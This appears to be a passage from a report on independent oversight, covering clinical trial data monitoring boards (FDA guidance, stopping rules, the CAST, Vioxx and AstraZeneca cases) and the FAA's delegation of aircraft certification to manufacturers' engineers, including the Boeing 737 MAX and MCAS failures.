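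These restrictions can go too far. The people who know most about a disease have often worked with companies that develop drugs for it, and a rule against any past contact would exclude them. Board work is occasional, so few members depend on it for a living. But a specialist may still hope for later consulting work or research money from the same company, and a fee schedule would not show this.

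The board works under a written charter that covers when it meets, who can attend, what reports it receives, who else may see interim data and how to deal with conflicts of interest. Either the sponsor or the board can draft the charter, subject to the other's agreement. The FDA's draft guidance adds procedures for removing members or disbanding the board, including telling the agency why, which would make it harder for a sponsor to quietly get rid of an inconvenient board.

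Ideally both sides agree on the charter before the first patient enrols. If they wrote it after seeing results, they could choose procedures that favoured the answer they wanted, or others could suspect them of doing so. The FDA can ask to read the charter in advance. If the board first meets before the trial starts, members can also question the trial's design and consent form while they are still easy to change.

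### Preparing the figures and holding the meetings

Board members usually rely on a separate statistician to combine the hospitals' data, compare the treatment groups and present the results. This person has no vote on the board, which has another statistician among its members.

Traditionally the trial's main statistician did this work, with the advantage of knowing the trial very well. But when the sponsor wants to change something, such as the number of patients, the main statistician takes part in the discussion and is the only person there who knows which change would help the drug look effective. Even a statistician who says nothing about the results may give them away through an expression or gesture.

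For that reason the FDA prefers a statistician from outside the company who has no part in managing the trial. It does not require this, and in 2006 it accepted that the traditional arrangement had mostly worked well. It also acknowledged that an outside contractor paid by the sponsor may feel some of the same pressure as an employee. An outside statistician may also not know details such as one hospital recording a symptom differently from the rest, so the FDA wants outside statisticians to have enough time and access to learn the trial.

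A typical board meeting begins with an open session, which the sponsor and the trial's lead doctors can attend. They discuss combined figures for both groups, such as how many patients have enrolled or dropped out and how late the data are. The sponsor can explain its plans and pass on news from other studies. Then everyone leaves except the board and the statistician presenting the results, and the board reviews deaths, side effects and benefits by treatment group in a closed session. If the sponsor has insisted on sending someone to the closed session, the FDA recommends that the board be able to meet alone afterwards.

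The board then gives the sponsor its recommendation, which is usually to continue the trial. The written report can be as short as "The DMC recommends that the study continue as designed" (DMC is another name for the board). The minutes of the closed session stay confidential until the trial ends, when the FDA may ask for them. The FDA can therefore check how a board reached its decisions, but generally only after they have taken effect.

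Some boards have worked with coded results, labelled A and B, without knowing which group was taking the drug. Supporters hoped this would make members more objective and limit the damage if somebody lost a report. The FDA recommends that members know the real assignments, because they cannot weigh a drug's risks against its benefits without knowing which group took it. A practical compromise is to print codes in the report and send members the key separately.

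### Why the sponsor agrees not to look

Most outside reviewers struggle to learn what a company already knows. A trial's monitoring board has this problem too, but it also knows how the patients are doing, which the sponsor does not. The sponsor knows how the drug works, what happened in earlier trials and which measurements are hard to collect. Board members bring their own knowledge of the disease, but most of what they learn about the drug comes from the sponsor.

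A company pays outsiders for information it cannot see because it wants regulators and doctors to believe the final result, and looking early can make them doubt it. Suppose another trial reports surprising news, and the sponsor decides to stop recruiting older patients or to judge the drug by a different measure. The sponsor can make this change on the merits if it has not seen its own trial's results. If it has, nobody can tell how far they influenced the decision, and no statistical correction can remove the effect. The FDA adds that staying blind may protect a commercial sponsor from problems under securities law.

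The sponsor therefore usually loses something if it breaks the secrecy, a deterrent that the NRC's rules on lunches and friendships lacked. The arrangement also depends on the sponsor being able to run the trial without seeing the results, which would be hard to copy in AI training, where developers adjust their work as results arrive.

Sponsors still sometimes want an early look at the results, for example to decide whether to build a factory. The FDA advises them to consult the agency first and to send the board written yes-or-no questions. The few employees who see the answers should stay out of running the trial. In some trials of very toxic treatments, the sponsor needs to follow unblinded safety data continuously to protect patients.

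A board with sole access to the results still doesn't see everything that happens in the trial. If hospitals send in data late, the danger may already be greater than the data show. The statistician can run extra analyses at the board's request, but cannot analyse what nobody measured. NASA's inspectors had the same difficulty with the Hubble mirror, whose final test data looked perfect because the instrument that produced them was faulty.

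The board may also need results from other trials. Another trial of the same drug may have found a safety problem, and in rare cases two boards might compare confidential results. The FDA expects them to get both sponsors' consent first. If the FDA knows of a danger from another trial, it can ask the sponsor to arrange contact between the agency and the board. In both cases, the board's contact with the other source depends on the sponsor.

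### The arithmetic of looking more than once

A board that checks results repeatedly has more chances to mistake luck for a real effect. Statisticians often summarise the difference between two groups as a number called z, which compares the difference with the variation expected from chance. If a drug does nothing, z will fall above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5 percent of the time, so a board that checks the results once and uses these limits has a 5 percent chance of a false positive.

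Now suppose the board looks five times and stops as soon as z passes 1.96 in either direction. The chance of at least one false positive is then about 14 percent, nearly three times the intended rate. It would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent, if the looks were independent, but each look includes all the earlier data.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a widely used solution in 1979. Their limits start very high and fall as the data build up. For five equally spaced looks, the limit at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*), which gives about 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. Together, these limits keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5 percent.

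In a hypothetical trial that illustrates the limits, one group takes a drug, another of equal size takes a placebo, and the board looks at the results after every 80 deaths until there have been 400. The value of z is approximately the difference in deaths between the groups divided by the square root of all deaths so far. If 49 people have died in one group and 31 in the other, z is about 18 divided by 8.9, or 2.0.

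| Look | Total deaths | O'Brien-Fleming limit | Narrowest split that passes it | Narrowest split that passes 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 4.56 | 61 to 19 | 49 to 31 |
| 2 | 160 | 3.23 | 101 to 59 | 93 to 67 |
| 3 | 240 | 2.63 | 141 to 99 | 136 to 104 |
| 4 | 320 | 2.28 | 181 to 139 | 178 to 142 |
| 5 | 400 | 2.04 | 221 to 179 | 220 to 180 |

With the O'Brien-Fleming limits, the board needs a gap of 42 deaths at every look. That gap is very large among the first 80 deaths, where chance alone would produce one about as large in only about one in 200,000 trials, but it is modest among 400 deaths. The early looks raise the gap needed at the end only from 40 deaths to 42.

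The sponsor usually proposes the limits, and the board should agree to them before it sees any unblinded results. The limits guide the board but do not bind it. If a drug passes the limit for benefit but also shows signs of a serious side effect, the FDA expects the board to use its judgement and perhaps continue the trial. Stopping for benefit before the trial reaches the limit is more damaging than continuing past it, because the 5 percent guarantee no longer holds and the result becomes hard to interpret.

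A board can also recommend stopping a trial for futility, which means the trial is very unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. The danger in that case is giving up on a drug that works.

### Why less evidence is enough for harm

The FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. If a board wrongly stops a trial for benefit, many thousands of future patients may receive an ineffective drug. If it wrongly stops a trial for harm, the world may lose a useful drug, but the participants no longer face the trial's risks. They accepted those risks because nobody knew whether the drug would help or harm them, not to help prove conclusively that it was harmful.

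This is another reason for members to know which group is taking the drug. A gap of 30 deaths might justify stopping the trial if the extra deaths were in that group, but not if they were in the placebo group.

The lower standard has exceptions. If a drug appears to prevent deaths but may also cause strokes, the board may need a precise estimate of the stroke risk to tell whether patients are better off. Boards also compare many kinds of side effect at once, so some differences will look alarming by chance. Sponsors can reduce this problem by naming likely harms in advance. In a large trial of hormone replacement therapy, for example, the organisers planned specifically to monitor breast cancer.

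When a drug causes an illness that patients often get anyway, only a comparison between groups can show the harm. People with diabetes often have heart attacks, so a doctor whose patient has one during a trial of a diabetes drug cannot tell whether the drug caused it. A board can see whether heart attacks are more common in the group taking the drug. The sponsor's staff review serious cases one by one, so they could miss the pattern even if they read every report.

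Besides stopping the trial, the board can recommend a lower dose, exclude patients who seem most at risk, add a screening test or have doctors tell participants about a newly discovered danger.

### Advice that the sponsor can reject

A board can only recommend ending a trial, and in almost all cases the sponsor is legally free to reject that recommendation. The FDA adds that it will rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor which decision to make.

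Sponsors still find it hard to reject a safety recommendation quietly. If the recommendation concerns serious and unexpected side effects, the sponsor has to investigate whether it must report them to the FDA and to the doctors running the trial. Those doctors generally have to inform their ethics committees, which can act on their own authority. The FDA also asks sponsors to tell it about safety recommendations they aren't legally required to report.

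Most of these routes, however, begin with the sponsor. A board that thinks a company is ignoring or misrepresenting it has no general right under the FDA's guidance to publish its concerns. A resident nuclear inspector cannot shut down a reactor, but reports to a government agency that can.

### Stopping a heart trial in 1989

People who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so many heart specialists prescribed drugs to suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, sponsored by a US government health institute, tested whether the drugs saved lives. It enrolled patients whose irregular beats had responded to one of three drugs and gave them either that drug or a placebo.

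In April 1989 the board recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. According to the investigators' preliminary report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that August, 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The drugs had suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate. The organisers stopped the trial of the third drug, moricizine, in 1991.

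Applying the rough formula above to all 78 deaths gives a z of about 3.85. That would not have been enough to stop the invented trial for benefit at its first look. The real trial had its own statistical plan, so the comparison is only illustrative. But it shows how an early result can be too weak to establish that a drug works and still be worrying enough to withdraw one.

No doctor treating these patients could have reached the board's conclusion alone, because sudden death is common after a heart attack. The case is strong evidence that pooled, unblinded results can overturn what experts believe, but weaker evidence about independence, since the sponsor was a public body with no drug to sell.

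### The heart risks of Vioxx

The board of the VIGOR trial oversaw a study with a commercial sponsor, the drug company Merck. The trial compared Merck's painkiller Vioxx with an older one, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck hoped to show that Vioxx caused fewer ulcers and less bleeding in the gut, and the trial did show this. Vioxx went on sale in the United States in 1999, while the trial was under way.

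*What have we learnt from Vioxx?*, a 2007 *BMJ* article by Harlan Krumholz and colleagues, describes what the board saw in November 1999. Of the patients taking Vioxx, 79 had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 of those taking naproxen. The groups were nearly equal in size, so the rough formula gives a z of about 3.5. The board let the trial continue and asked Merck for a plan to analyse heart problems.

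Krumholz and colleagues also reported that the board's chair had disclosed family holdings of about $70,000 in Merck stock and received a consulting contract from the company shortly before the trial ended. Some of these researchers had worked as consultants for people suing Merck, so they were not neutral either, but the figures and the contract are matters of record.

The board had a respectable argument for continuing the trial. Without a placebo group, it could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The trial was also within months of its end, and stopping early would have left the answer to the question about the gut less certain. But under either explanation, patients choosing between the two drugs faced a higher risk of heart attack with Vioxx, so the case for demanding less proof of harm applied to them. Doctors were also already prescribing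 Vioxx to people outside the trial, who could not learn what the board knew.

Nobody can show that the chair's ties to Merck affected the decision. A chair without them might have done the same, and the rest of the board agreed. But the ties left patients unable to judge whether the board had made a difficult decision honestly. The FDA later advised against continuing financial relationships and interests in a trial's outcome, and that advice applies to both the stock and the contract.

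The board did not control what Merck published. The main article, in November 2000, left out three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. They had occurred after the cut-off date for counting heart problems, which was a month earlier than the one for gut problems. With those three included, the totals were 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial with a placebo group found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. The journal's editors published an expression of concern about the article in 2005, and the authors replied that they had set the cut-off in advance.

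### A public dispute over a vaccine

In 2021 another board objected to what a sponsor told the public. On 22 March AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79 percent effective at preventing symptomatic illness in a trial of more than 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. The company based this figure on 141 cases recorded up to 17 February.

The board had seen later cases. It wrote to AstraZeneca and to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the government body that oversaw the board. Shortly after midnight, the institute announced that the board was concerned the company might have used outdated information and given an incomplete view of how well the vaccine worked. According to the *Washington Post*, which obtained the letter, the board thought the vaccine's efficacy might be between 69 and 74 percent.

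AstraZeneca replied that it had reported an analysis planned in advance. On 25 March it published an effectiveness figure of 76 percent, based on 190 cases. That was three percentage points below its first announcement and slightly above the board's range, so the episode does not show that the company seriously misled anyone about the vaccine. Critics of the institute could reasonably argue that the public rebuke harmed confidence in the vaccine more than a three-point difference justified.

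But the board was able to get the newer figures published within three days because it answered to a public institute as well as to AstraZeneca, and the institute was willing to speak publicly. A board appointed by the company alone and bound to confidentiality would have found this much harder. The Vioxx board had been in a weaker position when Merck's article left out heart attacks.

### The rules in 2026

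The FDA's 2006 guidance is still the final version, and it is advice to sponsors, not law. The agency's regulations require a board only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent first. Government bodies that fund trials often have stricter requirements.

The February 2024 draft would replace the 2006 guidance, but the FDA describes it on its website as neither final nor in effect. The draft reflects how the boards' work has grown. Sponsors now use boards in smaller trials and earlier stages of testing, and sometimes ask one board to oversee every trial of a drug. Some boards also apply changes the sponsor planned in advance, such as dropping a dose that is not working. The FDA wants charters to make clear that a board should not redesign a trial after seeing unblinded results, because such changes might bias the trial's results and how people interpret them. It also encourages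 sponsors to train new board members.

Outsiders have trouble checking how common or how good these boards are. The US government's public trial register includes a field for whether a trial has a board, but filling it in is optional. The FDA can ask for a board's records after a trial, though this helps it examine individual cases more than assess the overall quality of boards.

The main international standard is looser than the FDA's advice. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, adopted its revised guideline on running trials in January 2025. The European Medicines Agency's version, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), states only that a sponsor "may consider" setting up a board. If it does, the members should have relevant expertise and "managed conflicts of interest", which is a weaker requirement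 than avoiding conflicts. They should also follow written procedures and document their decisions. The principles and first annex took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025, and a second annex, on newer kinds of trial, follows on 15 January 2027.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, is also revising its 1998 policy on monitoring. In its announcement of a public meeting in May, NIH (2026) said it wanted more efficient and flexible monitoring. It released a draft on 2 November 2026 and is taking comments until 6 January 2027. The draft would extend monitoring from clinical trials to all the clinical research that NIH supports, according to *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*, a summary by the CITI Program, a research training organisation. Almost two-thirds of that research consists of studies that are not trials.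 Each study would need an approved monitoring plan before work with participants began, and riskier studies would receive more oversight.

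## Deputising the manufacturer's own engineers

A clinical trial's monitoring board relies on the sponsor for most of what it knows about the drug. By contrast, many of the designees who approve airliner designs for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, are the manufacturer's own engineers. They know the design first-hand, but the company whose work they approve pays their salaries.

### Why the FAA delegates

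The US government has used private individuals to examine and test aircraft since at least 1927. The FAA says it does this because it lacks the resources to keep up with a growing industry. The agency had about 700 engineers and 250 inspectors to oversee more than 1,600 manufacturers, according to *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015), an audit by the Inspector General of its parent department, the Department of Transportation.

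Certifying a new airliner takes an enormous amount of work. The bird-strike test covers one of many requirements for the engine, which is one of many systems on the aircraft. The FAA's design rules for large airliners have several hundred sections, and the manufacturer must show that it meets every one that applies.

The number of designees has grown much faster than the FAA's own staff. Downer recounts that between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees under the FAA's two main branches increased by 330 percent, while its certification staff grew by 31 percent. The FAA had about three designees for each member of staff in 1980 and 11 in 1992. GAO concluded in 1993 that designees were doing 90 to 95 percent of the regulatory work.

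The FAA also lacked technical knowledge. In 1989 an internal review found that FAA staff did not understand the flight management system on Boeing's 747-400, an advanced computer system, well enough to contribute usefully to the test requirements or check compliance. They had therefore delegated nearly all the work of certifying it. Branches responsible for advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75 to 95 percent of their test plans. Branches in less innovative fields, such as aircraft structures, delegated the least.

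The FAA tried to rebuild its expertise by hiring national specialists in subjects such as landing gear and advanced materials. It identified 23 subjects in which it needed a specialist, but authorised only 11 posts and filled eight.

### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

Downer argued in 2009 that the FAA would depend on designees even if it had unlimited money, and published the argument in the 2010 article *Trust and Technology*. Deciding what a test result means takes hands-on knowledge of the technology, as the bird-strike test illustrates. If an engineer leaves Boeing for the FAA, that knowledge gradually goes out of date.

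The people best able to judge an aircraft work for its manufacturer, so the public has little reason to take their word that it is safe. The FAA is accountable to the public but does not know enough to judge a new control system directly. Downer thinks the agency resolves this by turning a technical question into a social one, with its staff deciding whether the engineers vouching for the system are competent and honest. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation.

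FAA staff need some technical knowledge to do this, though less than a designer has. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for knowing a field well enough to talk to its specialists but not to do their work. An FAA engineer who talks to designees throughout a project can learn who is careful and which parts of the design worry people. One aviation engineer warned Downer about people who understand the technology but "value career progression above all else", a trait a regulator is unlikely to discover from a test report.

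If Downer is right, the FAA should put more effort into examining the competence and integrity of design teams, as the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, recommended in 1998. FAA staff also need regular contact with the engineers who sign approvals, and the agency should be more open about how much it relies on trust. After an airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, the head of the FAA told a Senate inquiry that when the agency calls an airline safe, "There is no gray area." Downer thinks such certainty shuts people out of a reasonable debate about whether manufacturers' interests match the public's, but also accepts that some privacy helps experts make difficult trade-offs.

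If a regulator relies on respected insiders and asks only whether these engineers are satisfied, it may also miss questions that they do not raise. For example, some safety campaigners want airliners to have smoke hoods and backward-facing seats, which could help people survive a crash. The FAA has trouble making a sustained case for such measures because it mostly treats a safe aircraft as one that does not crash.

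The evidence for Downer's strongest claim, that money could not close the gap, is mixed. The FAA delegated less in structures than in computing, which suggests that a regulator can keep up when a technology changes slowly. GAO reviewed the training records of 90 FAA certification engineers in 2004 and found that 43 percent had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification. Many had instead taken courses in subjects such as management and human relations. Downer thinks this shows that the FAA's main job is judging people, but it could equally mean that the agency had neglected technical training and made itself more dependent than it needed to be.

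### From a test to a certificate

Section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code allows the head of the FAA to delegate work to a "qualified private person" or to an employee under that person's supervision. This work can include the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, as well as issuing the certificate. The FAA can withdraw any delegation at any time and for any reason.

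In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor created the Designated Engineering Representative, an engineer authorised to approve technical data. The manufacturer usually nominates someone, and the FAA reviews the person's qualifications, experience and job performance before appointing them. Representatives may approve drawings, calculations and test reports, but only within a specified field, such as structures or engines. Some are independent consultants, while those who work for a manufacturer often hold senior technical jobs there.

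The procedure distinguishes between showing and finding. The company must show that its design complies with a rule, and then the FAA, or a designee acting for it, must find that it does. For a bird-strike test, the main steps are these:

1. The engine maker and the FAA agree which rules apply and how the company will show that it meets them.
2. An FAA inspector or a designee checks that the test engine matches the drawings. If it doesn't, the result may not apply to the engine that the company intends to sell.
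3. An FAA engineer or a designee watches the test.
4. The company's engineers write a report arguing that the result meets the rule.
5. A designee reviews the report and signs a statement that it complies. If the FAA has reserved the decision for itself, the designee can only recommend approval.
6. When the company has met all the rules, the FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design.

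Aircraft designs go through a similar process. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which the Senate Commerce Committee describes as a finding that the manufacturer built that aircraft to the approved design. The FAA can delegate this step too.

In principle the FAA writes the rules, designs the tests, sets the criteria for analysing results and makes the final decision on compliance. Designees are supposed to do routine work so that FAA staff can concentrate on the most critical safety questions. The 747-400 review showed that by 1989 the FAA had already given up some of its role for one of the newest systems on the aircraft.

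A designee can stop things more directly than a resident nuclear inspector or a trial's monitoring board can. If the designee refuses to sign, the company gets no approval unless the FAA or another designee grants it.

### The company becomes the designee

Some manufacturers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers have held delegated powers as organisations since the 1950s. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) replaced several such schemes with the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which was open to more kinds of organisation. The older schemes ended in November 2009. The FAA expected many individual designees at larger companies to give up their own appointments and join their employer's ODA unit.

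Under the new rule, the FAA authorises the company, which sets up a unit of at least two people to make the findings. The FAA stated that the unit's members "are not considered appointed by the FAA", and it changed its draft definition of a unit to avoid implying that they were the designees.

| | Individual engineering representative | Unit member under the 2005 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the person? | The FAA, usually after the company nominates them | The company, at first with FAA review |
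| Who holds the FAA's authority? | The individual | The company |
| Who reviews each person's work? | The FAA | The company, while the FAA oversees the unit and samples its work |
| Who keeps the records behind a design approval? | Normally the FAA | The company, which must show them to the FAA on request |

The FAA planned to review a company's choice of unit members only until the company had shown it could choose well. Boeing, Piper Aircraft and others objected even to this, because they thought the FAA should oversee the company's system instead of individuals. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Congress required the FAA to approve new unit members at airliner manufacturers.

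The 2005 rule also requires the company to follow a procedures manual that the FAA has approved, audit its own unit, and report within 48 hours any change that could affect its ability to meet the requirements. The company must give unit members enough authority and make sure that neither their other duties nor interference affects their findings. Unit members are legally separate from their employer when they perform delegated work. The FAA can inspect the unit's records at any time and can suspend or end the authorisation for any reason.

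Of the 36 people and organisations that commented on the proposal, 14 opposed it, including two unions that represent FAA employees. Some critics wanted the FAA to hire more inspectors instead. One predicted that overseeing systems would reduce technical oversight and eventually safety. The FAA replied that the change would free its staff for more critical work and that approvals by delegated organisations were as good as its own, but gave no measurements to support the comparison. It estimated that the industry would save $24.9 million between 2006 and 2015, about twice the cost of the change, though no company had supplied figures for its own savings.

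Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) makes it harder for the FAA to practise second-order regulation, which means judging engineers rather than their designs. The FAA has to know the engineers to judge them, but under ODA the company does much of the work of choosing and reviewing them. The FAA therefore has to rely on the company's judgement about which engineers to trust.

### Boeing's unit and the office that oversees it

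Boeing received separate authorisations for its commercial and defence businesses in 2009, and the FAA agreed to combine them in 2019. An expert panel set up under a 2020 law completed a review of the company in February 2024. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* puts Boeing's unit at more than 1,000 people, including engineers who approve designs and witness tests, manufacturing inspectors, and administrators.

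When the DOT Office of Inspector General examined the programme in 2015, Boeing was the only company whose ODA had a dedicated FAA oversight office. That office had about 40 staff. The two counts are more than eight years apart, so they don't give an exact ratio, but the difference in size is very large. The FAA did not know whether 40 people were enough, because it had not yet included the office in its model for estimating staffing needs.

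The audit found other weaknesses in how the FAA oversaw company units. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing delegated manufacturing work and reviewed only nine of them in fiscal year 2014. The auditors' statistician thought an appropriate sample would have been almost 60 people. Across six oversight teams, 70 of 159 FAA engineers and inspectors did not complete the minimum number of inspections, partly because they found the requirement confusing.

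When the FAA did carry out audits, it often focused on minor issues. Paperwork errors and similar problems made up about half of its 123 findings at five companies. One problem, involving informal notes left in a project folder, took more than a year to settle. Checks like these reveal little about an aircraft's design or the judgement of the engineers who approved it.

### Expertise, speed and divided loyalties

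Delegation is practical because designees understand the design and the manufacturer can schedule its own approvals without waiting for the FAA. That wait can be long. At four of the six FAA offices in the 2015 audit, team leaders were worried about staffing and a backlog of projects.

Supporters can also point to the safety record. Between 1982 and 1991, when delegation was growing quickly, there were 163 major accidents. Investigators identified the cause of 120 and attributed 15 of those (12.5 percent) to the aircraft's design or systems. Even *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the DOT Office of Inspector General's 2021 report after the 737 MAX crashes, called the FAA's historical safety record excellent.

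These results are good evidence that airliners can be very safe when manufacturers' employees approve most of the design, but they do not show how much delegation contributed. Manufacturers also often build on earlier designs and correct faults that crashes reveal. In a later paper, Downer argues that aviation engineers' methods for managing reliability are highly specific to their field. Accident statistics can also understate design problems, because investigators may record human error when a confusing cockpit leads a pilot to make a mistake.

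Several official reviews have largely dismissed worries about designees' conflict of interest, reasoning that a manufacturer also wants its aircraft to be safe. The history of the DC-10 supports this argument. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy the aircraft, and few ordered its successor. Its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually merged with Boeing. Engineers also told Downer that they and their families would fly on the aircraft they worked on.

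But a manufacturer also has strong reasons to finish quickly. Its future may depend on a new model, and a delay costs money immediately, while a crash is unlikely and may be years away. As Downer points out, if the company's self-interest were enough, nobody would need certification. The designee's interests also differ from the company's, because refusing to sign may save the company from disaster, but the designee's manager will notice only the delay.

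The FAA's expert panel found that supervisors with control over unit members' pay and careers also helped assess their delegated work each year. Even if unit members were protected from this pressure, engineers who helped design a system would not be its most impartial judges. The Perkin-Elmer staff who trusted the wrong instrument made an honest mistake, and a colleague with the same training and assumptions might have approved their work in good faith.

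The panel also heard that FAA staff were asking unit members about matters outside their delegated work, such as supplier oversight. This is understandable if designees are the agency's best source of inside knowledge, but it asks employees to report on their employer. The panel recommended that the FAA make sure its staff stop pressuring unit members to do this.

Delegation also works only if the company keeps its experts. The FAA's panel found that experienced staff had left Boeing or retired during the pandemic. The remaining experts were doing more of the delegated work, which could leave them less time to train others.

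Expertise is a good reason to use the manufacturer's engineers, but a weaker reason to let the manufacturer choose and manage them. The engineers would know just as much about the aircraft if the FAA appointed them individually. Individual appointments would take more of the FAA's time and might slow approvals, but FAA staff would know more about the people they were trusting.

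## How delegated approval failed on the 737 MAX, and what was repaired

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The FAA had left the final approval of MCAS to Boeing's ODA unit, the employees who make findings on the agency's behalf. Some unit members knew of weaknesses in the software and did not tell the FAA.

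### How MCAS grew more powerful

The MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger and sit further forward than those on earlier 737s, so its nose tends to rise more readily when the wing meets the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. MCAS counters this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail, without a command from the pilots.

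Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare situation, a tightening turn at high speed. That version acted only if the aircraft detected both a high angle of attack and strong g-forces, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Boeing later found that MCAS was also needed near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 the MAX programme's general manager and its chief project engineer approved a stronger version. A stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so the new MCAS could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, and MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight, so one faulty sensor could now trigger the system. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

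Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after this change, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The chief project engineer told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers.

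Boeing's safety case also relied on the assumption, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and respond within four seconds. The last two flights of the Lion Air aircraft showed how optimistic this was. On the flight before the crash, a newly fitted sensor gave false readings and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day's crew, whose manual did not explain MCAS, countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea.

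### How the FAA's part shrank

At the end of 2013 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans, the documents that set out how a company will show that part of the design meets the rules. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and it had delegated all 91 by the time it certified the aircraft in March 2017. The Columbian reported these figures from a 2020 timeline by the Transportation Department's Inspector General. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS for itself but handed final approval to Boeing late in the process, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

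A regulator can reasonably keep the review of an unfamiliar system until it understands the system, and then let the company finish the review. But most of the FAA's specialists knew only the earlier, 0.6-degree version of MCAS. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*, explained that the agency depends on the manufacturer to point out significant changes. Boeing had reasons not to draw attention to the change to MCAS.

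Delegated approval failed partly because of the cost of pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, which had 200 MAXs on firm order, a discount of at least $1 million on each if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS, the MAX's new flight-control software, as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A member of the Boeing unit that reviewed designs on the FAA's behalf agreed to the plan.

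In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved a stronger version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud the following year.

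### What reached the FAA's specialists

The House committee's documents and the Inspector General's interviews let readers compare what people at Boeing knew before the Lion Air crash with what the FAA knew. Courthouse News reported the interviews with FAA staff.

| Known at Boeing | Known at the FAA |
|---|---|
| In a 2012 simulator test, a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". At least four unit members knew. | The committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. |
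| The 2016 redesign made MCAS much stronger. | Flight-test staff knew. Certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. |
| A revised hazard assessment in 2016 rated a reaction slower than 10 seconds as catastrophic. | Boeing did not submit it. |
| After a test flight in June 2016, a unit member raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. | The unit member did not pass them on. |
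| By August 2017, Boeing knew that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. A unit member agreed to delay the repair until 2020. | Boeing did not tell the agency until after the crash. |

Boeing replied that it had no obligation to share the documents recording the 10-second result, and the House committee accepted that unit members had not always broken FAA rules by staying silent. Under those rules, a unit member could easily know something important and have no clear duty to report it.

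The most instructive case is from June 2016, when MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft during the flight. The unit member told Boeing colleagues about the concerns, but the colleagues, especially the test pilots, discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could eventually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is close to what happened in both crashes. The committee's published material on this exchange does not show anyone ordering the unit member to keep quiet. The engineers seem to have persuaded themselves that there was no problem, much as Perkin-Elmer's staff did with the Hubble mirror, and nobody from the FAA took part in the conversation.

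The FAA asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to review the certification. The team included specialists from nine foreign aviation authorities. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), its report, recommended that unit members have open lines to FAA engineers "without fear of punitive action or process violation". The team also asked whether the ODA process was so bureaucratic that it stifled necessary communication. This supports the concern that ODA weakened second-order regulation. An FAA engineer who talked regularly to the unit member who was worried in June 2016 might have heard about the worry without anyone filing a report.

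### Separating delegation from the other failures

The flaws in MCAS began as engineering mistakes. Boeing's designers let one sensor control a powerful system and relied on pilots to recover the aircraft. They would have made the same choices even if FAA employees had signed every approval.

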